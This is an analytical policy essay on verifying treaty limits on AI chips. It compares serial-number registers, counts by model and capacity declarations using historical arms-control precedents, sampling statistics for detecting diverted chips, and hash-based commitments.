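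A list of ship names did not show how rebuilding had changed the ships. Navies constantly updated their major ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. If the United States had used the full rebuilding allowance of 3,000 tons on each of its 18 ships, its fleet would have gained 54,000 tons, or 11%, without changing the list of names. Listing chips is simpler because operators replace an H100 rather than rebuild it, so its serial number is a good guide to what it can do.

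The negotiators also had to define how to measure a ship's tonnage. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Existing ships kept the ratings their governments had given them. A treaty on computing capacity should not make the same exception for existing chips.

No inspectors checked compliance with the interwar naval treaties. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had even considered an inspection body. Governments relied on good faith and on the naval officers at their embassies, and the study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the treaties. It also found that treaties with elaborate inspections were violated more often than those without. But the victors had imposed the most closely inspected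 of these treaties on Germany, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether inspections work.

The study wrongly rejected the charge that Germany had built capital ships above the tonnage limit it had agreed with Britain in 1935. The battleship *Bismarck* was officially 35,000 tons but displaced more than 40,000. Foreign officers could see the ship and read its name, but they could not weigh it. Chips pose the opposite problem, because outsiders can estimate a site's capacity from its power and cooling but cannot see the serial numbers.

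The treaty also left a large gap by not limiting the number of smaller warships, up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) describes how Japan and Britain turned to building cruisers, and how Japan's navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. A chip agreement could have the same effect if it exempted small clusters or defined an AI chip too narrowly. Owners would buy hardware they did not have to declare, and even an accurate register or total would leave it out.

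### Missiles by number and tanks by type

Two later treaties covered weapons that armed forces were still using and moving. New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, limited tanks and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The two treaties required quite different declarations.

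| | New START | CFE |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Long-range missiles and heavy bombers | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters |
| What states declared | Identifier, type and location of each | Number of each type, by site and unit |
| Full update | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Notice of changes | Most changes, usually within five days | Changes of 10% or more in a unit's holdings, within five days |

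Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), states declared how many weapons of each model a unit held. If a regiment swapped all 90 of its tanks for others of the same model, its entry stayed correct, and it could lose eight without having to report the change until the next annual declaration. The parties could accept this because a few dozen missing tanks would not decide a war in Europe, where each alliance was allowed 20,000. A single long-range missile can carry several nuclear warheads, so Washington and Moscow wanted to track each missile. One missing H100 poses very little danger but a thousand pose more, so chips call for something between counting by model and tracking every item.

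Even CFE relied on serial numbers when states destroyed equipment to get below their limits. Inspectors could record each tank's number beforehand and check it afterwards, so an owner could not present the same wreck twice. A chip agreement that otherwise used only totals could apply the same check to destroyed chips with little extra effort.

CFE's first declarations also left out tens of thousands of heavy weapons that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, before signing. Western governments knew about the move but could not tell from the declarations where any particular tank had gone. States negotiating a chip agreement could likewise move hardware before the first declaration. Registering chips from the factory onwards would help only with those made after registration began, unless manufacturers opened their old sales records.

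Baker found no known major detection failures under New START and two earlier treaties with similar checks. The other side detected the few serious violations that came to light, such as the development of a banned missile. This is good evidence for detailed declarations combined with inspections and satellites, but it can't show how much the identifiers contributed.

The comparison with chips is weakest on the number of changes. The US State Department counted more than 25,000 New START notices exchanged between the two countries in the first 12 years, or about six a day. The example site alone would make 8 to 25 repair swaps a day. Officials could handle New START's notices individually, but a chip register would need software to process most of the changes.

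New START also showed that a register loses value once reporting stops. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the required data. American officials still had the last list of Russia's missiles, but each later move or replacement made it less accurate.

### Iran's spare centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a rule for replacing broken centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, failed often. The deal allowed Iran to keep 5,060 IR-1s for enrichment at Natanz, its main plant, for ten years. Iran had to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring and could take them out only to replace failed or damaged ones.

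Under the deal's technical annex, Iran could not make new IR-1 centrifuges until its stock of spares fell to 500. It could then make only enough to keep the stock at that level, and no faster than the average monthly rate at which its centrifuges had been failing. Reporting false failures would therefore not have helped Iran unless it could also get the replacements out of a monitored storeroom.

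A chip agreement could borrow this rule. The example site would keep its spares in a room with seals and cameras, and technicians would swap dead chips for working ones on camera. Deliveries of new spares could not exceed the site's average failure rate, 250 chips a month in the low case or 750 in the high case. An operator who diverted 1,000 chips and reported them as failures would run short of spares and have to produce 1,000 dead chips.

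The rule worked for Iran partly because the deal froze the technology, so one old IR-1 could replace another for the whole ten years. Chip manufacturers stop making a model after a few years, so replacements would eventually have to be newer and faster. A chip agreement would need to limit the capacity of the spares as well as their number.

The deal also required Iran to declare all of its rotor tubes and bellows, which are key centrifuge parts, and the IAEA could verify them by counting and numbering. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped this monitoring in February 2021. The agency later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges and their parts. Inspectors could still count the machines at declared plants, but they had no reliable way to work out how many Iran had made since the monitoring stopped. A chip register would suffer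 less from such a gap if the manufacturer was in another country and kept reporting its sales.

### Serial numbers in a war

American law requires the Pentagon to monitor how other countries use the weapons it supplies. For the most sensitive items, such as shoulder-fired missiles and night-vision devices, officials normally check serial numbers soon after delivery and then once a year. The United States tried to do this in Ukraine during a major war.

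The Pentagon's inspector general reported the results in January 2024, in *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine*. As of June 2023, Ukraine had received 39,139 of these items, worth about $1.7 billion. Inventories were overdue for items worth more than $1 billion, or 59% of the total value. The US embassy had few people for the work, and they could not travel freely, especially to the front. The Pentagon had already relaxed its rules in December 2022 to let Ukrainian forces scan and report serial numbers themselves.

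An overdue inventory is not evidence of theft, and the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons. Many of the items were missiles, which leave nothing to inspect after they are fired. If a soldier does not report a launch, the missile stays on the books, just as it would if someone had sold it.

The number of items in Ukraine is close to the 40,000 H100s that would leave the example site in a single upgrade, but the chips would be much easier to track. Before a sale, they stay in a building with power and a network, software can read most of their serial numbers every day, and a failed chip is still there to examine. After a sale, the situation is more like Ukraine's, because thousands of chips may go to small buyers in several countries. Without enough inspectors, an agreement that required annual checks on all of these chips would soon have more overdue entries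 than current ones.

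## Which diversions each form can reveal

If someone moved 1,000 H100s, 1% of the example site's chips, to an undeclared building and ran them at 40% of their rated speed, the chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of rated speed in their examples, which would cut the time to under 12 days. Their draft also sets a lower limit, 10^23 operations, for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The missing chips could reach that limit in one to three days.

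Inspectors look for particular chips if they have a register, but if they have only a declared total, they measure how much capacity is left. These tasks need different statistics.

### How many serial numbers to check

Inspectors with a register of serial numbers can pick some at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that inspectors don't have to check every one.

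The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of chips listed, d the number missing and n the number checked. The chance that a particular missing chip escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them escape, written β, is approximately

β = (1 − n/N)^d

Solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula for nuclear material and rounds the result up. For the example site, with 1,000 chips missing and a 5% chance of detecting none of them, n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 299.1, which rounds up to 300 checks.

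| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 50% chance of finding at least one | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 24 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 17 | 3,996 | 12,668 | 16,157 |

The IAEA counts a 90% chance of detection as "high", so 95% is a fairly strict standard. The loss in the last row is one chip more than the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Random checks are a poor way to find a loss that small, since inspectors would have to look at about a sixth of the site.

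The most important assumption is therefore how many missing chips would matter. In 2023, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. By that standard, 30 checks at the example site would be plenty. If better algorithms kept cutting the number of chips needed to a third each year, the sample would have to grow from 300 to about 900 after one year and 2,700 after two.

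The sample inspectors need also grows in proportion to the number of chips listed. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing means checking about 0.3% of the list, whether it covers one site or a whole country. Shavit found the same pattern when the goal is to detect declared chips that had been used in a forbidden training run. To catch a run of 2.56 × 10^24 operations with 90% probability, inspectors would check about 3% of the chips a year, whether the owner had 100,000 or 10 million.

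This helps detect losses spread across many sites. If 100 sites like the example each lost 10 chips, 300 checks at one site would have only a 3% chance of finding a missing chip. Making 300 checks at every site would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 missing chips. Shavit therefore suggests treating all the owners as if they were one, although this would raise the total number of checks to 30,000.

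Inspectors could also check a few chips every day, as Shavit proposes for catching a training run before it finishes. If they checked ten a day, they would have a 50% chance of selecting at least one of the 1,000 missing chips within a week and a 95% chance within 30 days. If the missing chips needed only 12 days to reach 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to check 25 a day to have the same 95% chance in that time.

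All these figures hold only if an inspector who looks for a missing chip always notices it is missing. If a false label fools the inspector half the time, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

### Mismatches at an honest site

A mismatch is strong evidence of diversion only if mismatches are rare at honest sites. With quarterly updates and the 9% replacement rate, about 1.1% of the entries in a register of exact positions are stale on an average day. At an honest site, 300 checks would therefore find about three mismatches on average, and 96% of inspections would find at least one. If 1,000 chips were also missing, the average would rise to about six.

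Inspectors would first try to explain each mismatch using the dead chips and the repair records. The IAEA calls such a mismatch a discrepancy, and may conclude that material is missing if nobody can explain it. If inspectors can clear every innocent mismatch this way, 300 checks are still enough, and the stale entries only add about three cases to follow up per visit.

If they can't clear any, they have to judge from the number of mismatches alone. That means telling a site where 1.1% of entries are wrong from one where 2.1% are. Call these shares p₀ and p₁, and accept a 5% risk of accusing an honest site and a 5% risk of missing the diversion. By the usual bell-curve approximation,

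n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of the curve. The result is about 1,660 checks. Inspectors would expect 18 mismatches at the honest site and 35 at the other, and would raise the alarm at 26.

| Replacement rate and updates | Stale entries | Innocent mismatches in 300 checks | Checks needed if inspectors can clear none |
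|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, monthly, on average | 0.37% | 1 | 850 |
| 9%, quarterly, on average | 1.1% | 3 | 1,700 |
| 9%, quarterly, just before an update | 2.2% | 7 | 2,800 |
| 3% but replacing whole boards, just before a quarterly update | 5.9% | 18 | 6,500 |

The records help a great deal even if inspectors can use them to explain only some of the innocent mismatches. If inspectors could explain nine out of ten, about 570 checks would be enough, and they would raise an alarm at three unexplained cases.

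Even 1,700 checks may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes inspectors know that honest replacements make 1.1% of entries stale, and replacement rates are too uncertain for that. A site whose chips failed twice as often would have 2.2% stale entries and look just like a site that had lost 1,000 chips. Checking more serial numbers would measure the share of mismatches more precisely but wouldn't show what caused them. To find the cause, inspectors would need to examine the records and the dead chips.

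Inspectors could avoid most stale entries by requiring the operator to update the register when they arrive, before they name any serial numbers. The IAEA does something similar at fuel factories, where operators file data almost in real time and inspectors come at short notice on random dates. If entries were at most a day old, 300 checks would produce an innocent mismatch in about 7% of inspections, even at the 9% replacement rate. A register that lists only the building has much the same advantage.

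The problem also shrinks if chips last as long elsewhere as they did on Delta. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* puts the replacement rate on Delta at about 0.45% a year for both models together. At that rate, with quarterly updates, about 55 of the example site's entries would be stale on average, and 85% of inspections with 300 checks would find no innocent mismatch.

### The smallest loss that shows in a total

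For a capacity declaration, inspectors measure the site's FLOP/s and compare the result with the declared total. Suppose the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard error of σ. If inspectors raise the alarm whenever a result is more than 1.645σ below the declared total, they will wrongly suspect 5% of honest sites. For a loss to trigger the alarm 95% of the time, the true capacity must be another 1.645σ lower. Therefore

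smallest loss that inspectors reliably find = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ ≈ 3.3σ

With a standard error of 2%, σ is 2,000 H100s, and the smallest such loss is about 6,600 H100s. That many chips could perform 10^24 operations in four and a half days at 40% of their rated speed.

| Standard error | Smallest loss found 95% of the time | Chance of an alarm when 1,000 H100s are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,600 H100s | 13% |
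| 1% | 3,300 H100s | 26% |
| 0.5% | 1,650 H100s | 64% |
| 0.3% | 990 H100s | 95% |

A 13% chance of detection is little better than the 5% chance of a false alarm. To find 1,000 missing chips reliably, inspectors need a standard error of about 0.3%, which is demanding for a benchmark or a power reading. Satellite estimates are far too imprecise. With errors as large as Epoch AI's, inspectors would reliably find a loss only when it reached about 58% of the site.

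A 5% rate of false alarms may also be too high. For 200 sites inspected four times a year, it means 40 false alarms annually. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable rate. A 1% rate would cut the false alarms to eight a year, but raise the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably find from 3.3σ to 4σ, or about 7,900 chips with a 2% error.

Repeating the measurement would reduce σ, but with a 2% error inspectors would need 44 independent measurements to find 1,000 missing chips. Comparing a site with its own earlier results might work better, because an error that affects every reading equally cancels out. If the remaining random error were 0.2% per reading, the difference between two readings would have an error of about 0.28%, and inspectors could reliably find a loss of about 930 chips. But they would have to know about every other hardware change between the readings,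 and the comparison can't show whether chips were already missing at the first reading.

If inspectors count every chip and find 99,000 H100s where the state declared 100,000, then 1,000 are missing, give or take a few counting mistakes. A full count by model can therefore reveal some losses just as well as a register of serial numbers can, without identifying individual chips.

### Five cases in the three forms

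The table assumes that inspectors have access to the site. It also assumes that they can resolve innocent mismatches in serial accounting and that they count every chip in a count by model.

| Case | Serial accounting | Count by model | Capacity declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips leave at once | Yes, with about 300 checks | Yes | Only with an error near 0.3% |
| 1,000 chips leave over a year | Yes, often within six months | Yes | Only with an error near 0.3%, and faster replacements can cancel the loss |
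| 1,000 working chips written off as failed | Yes, if the operator must produce the dead chips | Partly, if inspectors also count the dead chips | No |
| 40,000 H100s replaced by about 17,600 faster chips | Yes, including which chips left | Shows that 40,000 left, but not which | No |
| 1,000 chips never declared, at an undeclared place | Only with production records | Only with production records | Only with production records |

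### A sudden removal

When the 1,000 chips leave together, serial accounting and a count by model both reveal the loss at the next inspection. The register also identifies the missing chips by serial number, so inspectors can look for them at other sites or in sales records, while the count shows only how many are unaccounted for.

Explaining the computing capacity figure takes some work because hundreds of chips may be away for repair. Inspectors would have to ask each repair depot how many chips it was holding for the site. With serial numbers, they could ask about specific chips.

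A count can also include the same chip twice if inspectors visit two sites on different days and someone moves the chip in between. The IAEA deals with the same problem by inspecting several facilities at once or within a short period. Inspectors who record serial numbers can instead compare the lists from the two sites and investigate any number that appears on both.

Under a capacity declaration, the diversion lowers the site's true total by 1%, from 98.9 × 10^18 to 97.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If the state leaves the declared total unchanged, whether inspectors notice depends on the standard error of their measurement. If the state files a new total 1% lower, the new declaration is true, and even the most accurate measurement will confirm it. The agreement would need a separate rule requiring states to say where the lost capacity went.

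### A slow removal

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, which happens in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which many small losses add up over an accounting period. Suppose 250 of the example site's chips disappear each quarter for a year, and inspectors check 300 serial numbers at the end of each quarter.

| Inspection | Chips missing by then | Chance that this inspection finds one | Chance that some inspection has found one |
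|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 250 | 53% | 53% |
| Second quarter | 500 | 78% | 89% |
| Third quarter | 750 | 89% | 99% |
| Fourth quarter | 1,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors would probably find a missing chip by the middle of the year, but 500 chips would already have gone.

Quarterly updates also help distinguish a slow diversion from ordinary repairs. After repairs, the operator knows where the chips are and can correct any outdated entries in the next register. But if a chip was diverted, the operator has to keep listing it at the site or report that it went somewhere it never arrived. Inspectors could list the chips they asked for but were not shown, and ask for them again after the next update.

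A full count at the end of each quarter would show another 250 chips missing. Measuring total computing capacity is much less effective, because it falls by only 0.25% a quarter. The IAEA adds up small differences from successive periods and looks for trends. That is the right method here too, but repairs that bring in faster chips could offset the entire loss. A count by model would not have this weakness, because the faster chips would be listed separately.

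### Working chips written off as failed

An operator could hide a diversion by reporting that 1,000 H100s have failed when they are working elsewhere. The IAEA's glossary describes an equivalent problem in nuclear accounts, where an operator can use unverified entries for waste, losses and corrections to make the books balance after a diversion.

Serial numbers alone don't stop an operator from diverting chips by falsely reporting that they have failed. If that report were enough to remove 1,000 chips from the register, no random sample could include them. The draft treaty guards against this by keeping broken chips on the register until officials certify their destruction.

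Under that rule, inspectors need few checks because they can sample the failed chips separately. In the low case, suppose the site has 3,000 real failures awaiting destruction, plus the 1,000 false ones. With N = 4,000 and d = 1,000, the formula gives 12 checks for a 95% chance of asking for at least one chip that the operator can't produce. In the high case, with 9,000 real failures, it gives 30 checks.

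An unusually high failure rate would also be suspicious. If a site that normally had 3,000 failures a year reported 4,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, since random variation would usually be about 55 failures either way. A bad batch of chips or a cooling fault could still explain the rise, so it would be a good reason to check the dead chips, but not to accuse anyone.

With a count by model, officials could discover that an operator who had reported 4,000 dead chips had only 3,000. But they couldn't tell whether a dead chip had failed that year or had been in a storeroom since before the agreement, so the operator could make up the difference with older dead chips. Baker suggests having inspectors or cameras present when operators destroy chips, or requiring operators to store old chips until they are obsolete. Those measures would help under any of the three forms, but without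 serial numbers officials still couldn't match a destroyed chip to the one the operator had reported.

A capacity declaration gives inspectors nothing to check. If the operator replaces the 1,000 diverted chips with new H100s, the total stays the same. If it doesn't, the state can declare a lower total, which will be correct.

### An upgrade that leaves the total unchanged

The largest loss in the five cases needs no false entry in a capacity declaration. Suppose the operator replaces 40,000 H100s with a newer model that performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, about 2.3 times as many as an H100. To keep the site's capacity the same, it needs

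40,000 × 989 × 10^12 ÷ (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 17,600 new chips

Even a perfect measurement of total computing capacity would show no difference. Yet the 40,000 H100s that were removed could perform 10^24 operations in under 18 hours at 40% of their rated speed.

The count by model would change from 100,000 H100s to 60,000 H100s and about 17,600 of the newer model. Inspectors would know at once that 40,000 H100s had left and could ask where they went. If the operator named a buyer, inspectors could check whether the buyer's count had risen by 40,000. That check can fail if the buyer also gets H100s from other suppliers, because 39,000 from the example site and 1,000 from elsewhere would raise the count by the same amount.

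With serial accounting, inspectors can follow each of the 40,000 chips to its next owner. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask the new owners to show them those chips. If 1,000 chips had never arrived, a sample of 120 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Supporters of capacity declarations could reasonably object that this case depends on the state declaring only the total. If it also had to declare deliveries, the site's accounts would start at 98.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, add 39.6 × 10^18 in new chips, and still end at 98.9 × 10^18. Inspectors could work out that 39.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s of older hardware had left the site, just as nuclear inspectors work out material unaccounted for.

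Reporting the capacity of every delivery and removal is a good solution, but it gives up much of the simplicity of a single total. Officials would need the number and model of the chips to calculate the capacity of each delivery. A state that reported those details for every delivery and removal would give inspectors almost everything they need for a count by model.

### Chips that nobody declared

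Random checks can find missing chips only if someone has listed them. If a state has 1,000 H100s that it never declared, inspectors could check all 100,000 serial numbers at the example site and find nothing wrong. They would also find nothing wrong if they checked a correct chip count or a correct total of computing capacity for the site.

Inspectors have a better chance of finding undeclared chips if the chips are inside a declared site. Baker describes inspections in which officials count the chips in the server rooms and read some of their identifiers. They pick a chip and look for its number in the register, rather than starting with a number in the register and looking for the chip. With 1,000 unlisted chips among 101,000, about 300 such checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A full count would also show 1,000 more chips than were declared, though a 1% excess in total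 computing capacity would be as hard to measure as a 1% loss.

To detect chips at an undeclared site, inspectors need records from elsewhere, above all from the manufacturers. Suppose Nvidia's records show that it delivered 101,000 H100s to a state that has declared 100,000. If both lists include serial numbers, inspectors can compare them to identify the 1,000 undeclared chips. With only counts of each model, they would know that 1,000 H100s were unaccounted for, but not which ones. With only total computing capacity, they would find a gap of about 10^18 FLOP/s, which might be 1,000 H100s or some other mixture of chips.

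The comparison is rarely this simple, because owners resell chips and throw them away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that American export records give the total number of chips shipped, not how many are still at a site. The US government requires inventory logs and reports twice a year from one group of approved foreign data centres, but not from exporters in general. A treaty would need similar records of every chip resold or destroyed. Without them, many of the 1,000 serial numbers might belong to chips that an honest owner had scrapped years earlier.

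Someone also has to check the production records. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, keeping records of the materials factories buy, and monitoring what leaves the factory. Scher and Thiergart add inventory audits by inspectors at the factories, and judge that building an entire chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult. The draft treaty would stop production at any factory without monitoring in place.

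These measures work best for new chips. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, to show that nobody is secretly collecting large numbers of them. They expect existing chips to be a challenge, but think inspectors could perhaps trace many of them after the fact. Until inspectors do so, an initial declaration in any of the three forms could leave out older chips and still look complete.

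Nuclear history suggests this case deserves at least as much attention as the other four. Baker found no sign that any state had tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to take some but never did. The known failures involved undeclared facilities, and in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated such facilities, it had learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies. States may have avoided the declared facilities because inspectors were checking them, so this record is not a reason to check declared chips less carefully.

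## Secrecy, cost and declarations that combine both forms

Serial accounting can reveal more kinds of diversion than a capacity declaration can, but a state might still prefer to declare only totals if they give away fewer secrets and cost less. Totals do protect secrets better, but they save less money than they seem to because a total, though cheap to file, is hard to check accurately.

### What a rival could learn

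A rival who sees a site's declared totals learns that the site exists, where it is, how big it is and how fast it is growing. That is most of what someone planning an attack or sabotage would want to know. A large commercial site's total may not be secret anyway, since outsiders can estimate the capacity of a 100-megawatt building from satellite images. A few hundred chips inside a military base are much harder to spot, so even their total could be sensitive. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

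States have disclosed comparable facts before. Baker notes that nearly all states revealed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

More detailed declarations add to what a rival learns.

| A rival could learn | Serial accounting | Count by model | Capacity declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
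| Location, size and growth of the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement rate | Yes | No | No |
| Seller and delivery date of each chip | Yes, with sales records | No | No |

The mix of chip models hints at what a site does. For example, many H200s at a military base would suggest that the base runs large AI models, which need the H200's extra memory. The replacement rate shows how reliable the chips are and how many spares the country has to buy. In the low case, about 740 new serial numbers would appear at the example site each quarter, enough for a rival to estimate the replacement rate to within about 7%.

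The most damaging information a serial number reveals may be the chip's sales history, which anyone with access to the manufacturer's records can look up. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Nvidia's chips reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. If a Chinese register listed a chip that Nvidia's records showed going to a reseller in Malaysia, American officials would suspect smuggling and know where to start looking. They can fine foreign resellers and seek their extradition, so China would have a good reason to reject such a register or demand an amnesty for past sales. A count by model would reveal that China held restricted chips, but not who had supplied them.

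Declaring only totals would not keep deliveries secret if the agreement also required 14 days' notice of every transfer, as the draft treaty does. States that want to hide their suppliers would have to renegotiate that rule too.

### Records that operators already keep

Supporters of serial accounting can reply that operators keep these lists anyway. An H100 costs about $31,000, so its owner has good reason to know where it is. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, similarly argues that the United States and Russia keep their own warhead databases accurate because an error could mean a lost weapon, and that a fake second database would create the same danger. Approved foreign data centres already report their chip inventories to the US government twice a year.

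These examples show that operators can easily compile a list, but handing it over raises objections. The foreign data centres report to the US government in return for American chips, but governments would be far more reluctant to report on their military sites. The United States and Russia do not give each other their warhead databases, and Perry designed a system so that they would not have to. A central register would also bring together data now spread across many companies' computers, so a single spy or break-in could expose all of it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise power. An agreement could avoid much of this risk by leaving the lists with the operators and having them reveal only parts.

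### Paperwork and inspections

If states file quarterly, each form requires four reports a year. The difference is in how many entries change.

| Form | Entries changed by repairs in a year | Entries changed by one upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Serial accounting | 6,000–18,000 | 80,000 |
| Count by model | 0 | 2 |
| Capacity declaration | 0 | 1 |

Each repair swap changes two register entries, one for the chip removed and one for its replacement. At Delta's measured rate of about 0.45% a year, the example site would have only about 450 swaps and 900 changed entries. The zeros are based on the assumption that technicians replace each chip with one of the same kind.

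Even the high case of 9,000 swaps a year is manageable. At five minutes per swap, the work would take a clerk 750 hours a year, less than half of a full-time job, at a site whose chips cost about $3 billion.

Inspections cost more than paperwork. In 2023, Baker roughly estimated the work of inspecting AI chips and compared it with that of the IAEA, which carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. He cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres of all kinds and expected far fewer to hold advanced AI chips. Inspecting 200 AI sites four times a year would take 800 visits, well below the IAEA's annual total. But the draft treaty covers any cluster bigger than 16 H100s. If a tenth of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were in clusters of 1,000, inspecting just those clusters four times a year would take about 8,000 visits.

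Baker also estimated that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year. For AI, he assumed a future with 2.5 billion chips and a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of detection. For today's 20.2 million chips, his formula gives about 4,650 checks a year if a violation uses 10,000 chips. If it uses only 1,000 chips and could be finished in a month, inspectors would need about 46,500 checks every month, or 560,000 a year. His conclusion that the burden would be similar to the IAEA's therefore depends heavily on the size of the violation.

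The operator also loses computing time. Baker cautiously assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, so four inspections a year, each checking 300 chips, would take 0.33% of the example site's computing time. If technicians stopped only the server holding the chip, for half a day, the loss would be 0.013%. Checking total capacity with four one-hour benchmark runs a year across the whole site would take 0.046%, but this method is much worse at revealing missing chips.

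Shavit cautions that the strictest checks may have limited value if they make states less likely to comply. This is a reason to look for designs that reveal fewer serial numbers but keep most of their value for detecting violations.

### A list that stays on site

In the simplest combined design, the state declares only the site's total capacity, and the operator keeps the serial list on a computer in the building. Inspectors arrive at short notice. The operator updates the list, shows them how many chips of each model it contains, and then shows them 300 lines that the inspectors pick at random. Technicians lead them to those chips. Afterwards the inspectors report how many chips they found, but they take no serial numbers off the site.

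This is a variation on the random checks that Baker and Shavit describe, in which the inspectors' organisation already has the list. Wasil and colleagues likewise suggest comparing the identifiers that inspectors find with the state's declared inventories.

When a technician replaces a failed chip with a spare, the operator updates the list of serial numbers, and nobody outside the building learns of the repair. After an upgrade, the operator rewrites 40,000 lines of the list, and the state declares a new total capacity if it has changed.

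Inspectors would probably discover 1,000 missing chips if the operator had left them on the list, but the operator could delete their entries before the next visit and declare a lower total. It could also replace 40,000 H100s with 17,600 faster chips, and both the list and the total would be correct. The inspectors have no earlier list to compare with the current one, so they have to trust that the operator hasn't rewritten it.

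Locking a printed copy of the list in a sealed safe after each visit would help. Inspectors could compare it with the new list on their next visit, but they would be relying on a seal in a building that the operator controls.

### A sealed list with a fingerprint

A state can use cryptography to commit to a document before revealing it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of the text changes the hash completely. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. The state can therefore give other states the hash without telling them anything about the document's contents. If it later produces an altered version, the hash will not match.

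*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed this method for North Korea, which might fear that a full declaration of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at the start and reveal one site at a time. Researchers have since also suggested commitments for AI. Under Shavit's proposal, developers would hand over hashes of their training records and later reveal the records on computers that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could demand the originals afterwards.

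The same method would work for a list of chips:

1. The operator numbers every slot in the server halls, workshop and storeroom, and writes one line for each with the serial number and model of the chip in it.
2. It adds a long random number to each line and hashes the result.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A list of 100,000 lines takes 17 rounds.
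4. The state deposits the final hash with the other parties, along with the site's total capacity.
5. Inspectors pick 300 slots at random.
6. For each slot, the operator reveals the line, its random number and the 17 other hashes needed to recompute the final one. If the result matches the deposit, the line was on the original list, and the inspectors go to look at the chip.

The random numbers in the second step matter because serial numbers are easy to guess. A 13-digit number has 10 trillion possible values, and a computer making a billion guesses a second could hash them all in under three hours.

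Numbering the slots also prevents the operator from listing one chip twice to cover for a missing one, because inspectors who picked the second slot would not find the chip listed there. Philippe and colleagues similarly give each point on the map its own place in their tree.

Neither side should control the choice of slots. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could use public random number generators to select missile silos and show that they are empty. For chips, the state would have to deposit the hash before anyone knew the random numbers.

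When an H100 fails, a technician takes it to the workshop and fits a spare from the storeroom. The operator changes the lines for the three slots involved, and the state deposits a new final hash, which is 64 characters long however many chips moved. Perry's warhead system would add a history. Each new entry about a warhead contains the hash of the previous one, so the other side can trace a repair back a step and see what was done and where, but not the other details. Each entry also comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For a chip, the proof might show that it had moved only to a permitted place. Perry designed the system for several updates a day, so an upgrade with 80,000 changed entries would be a much harder test.

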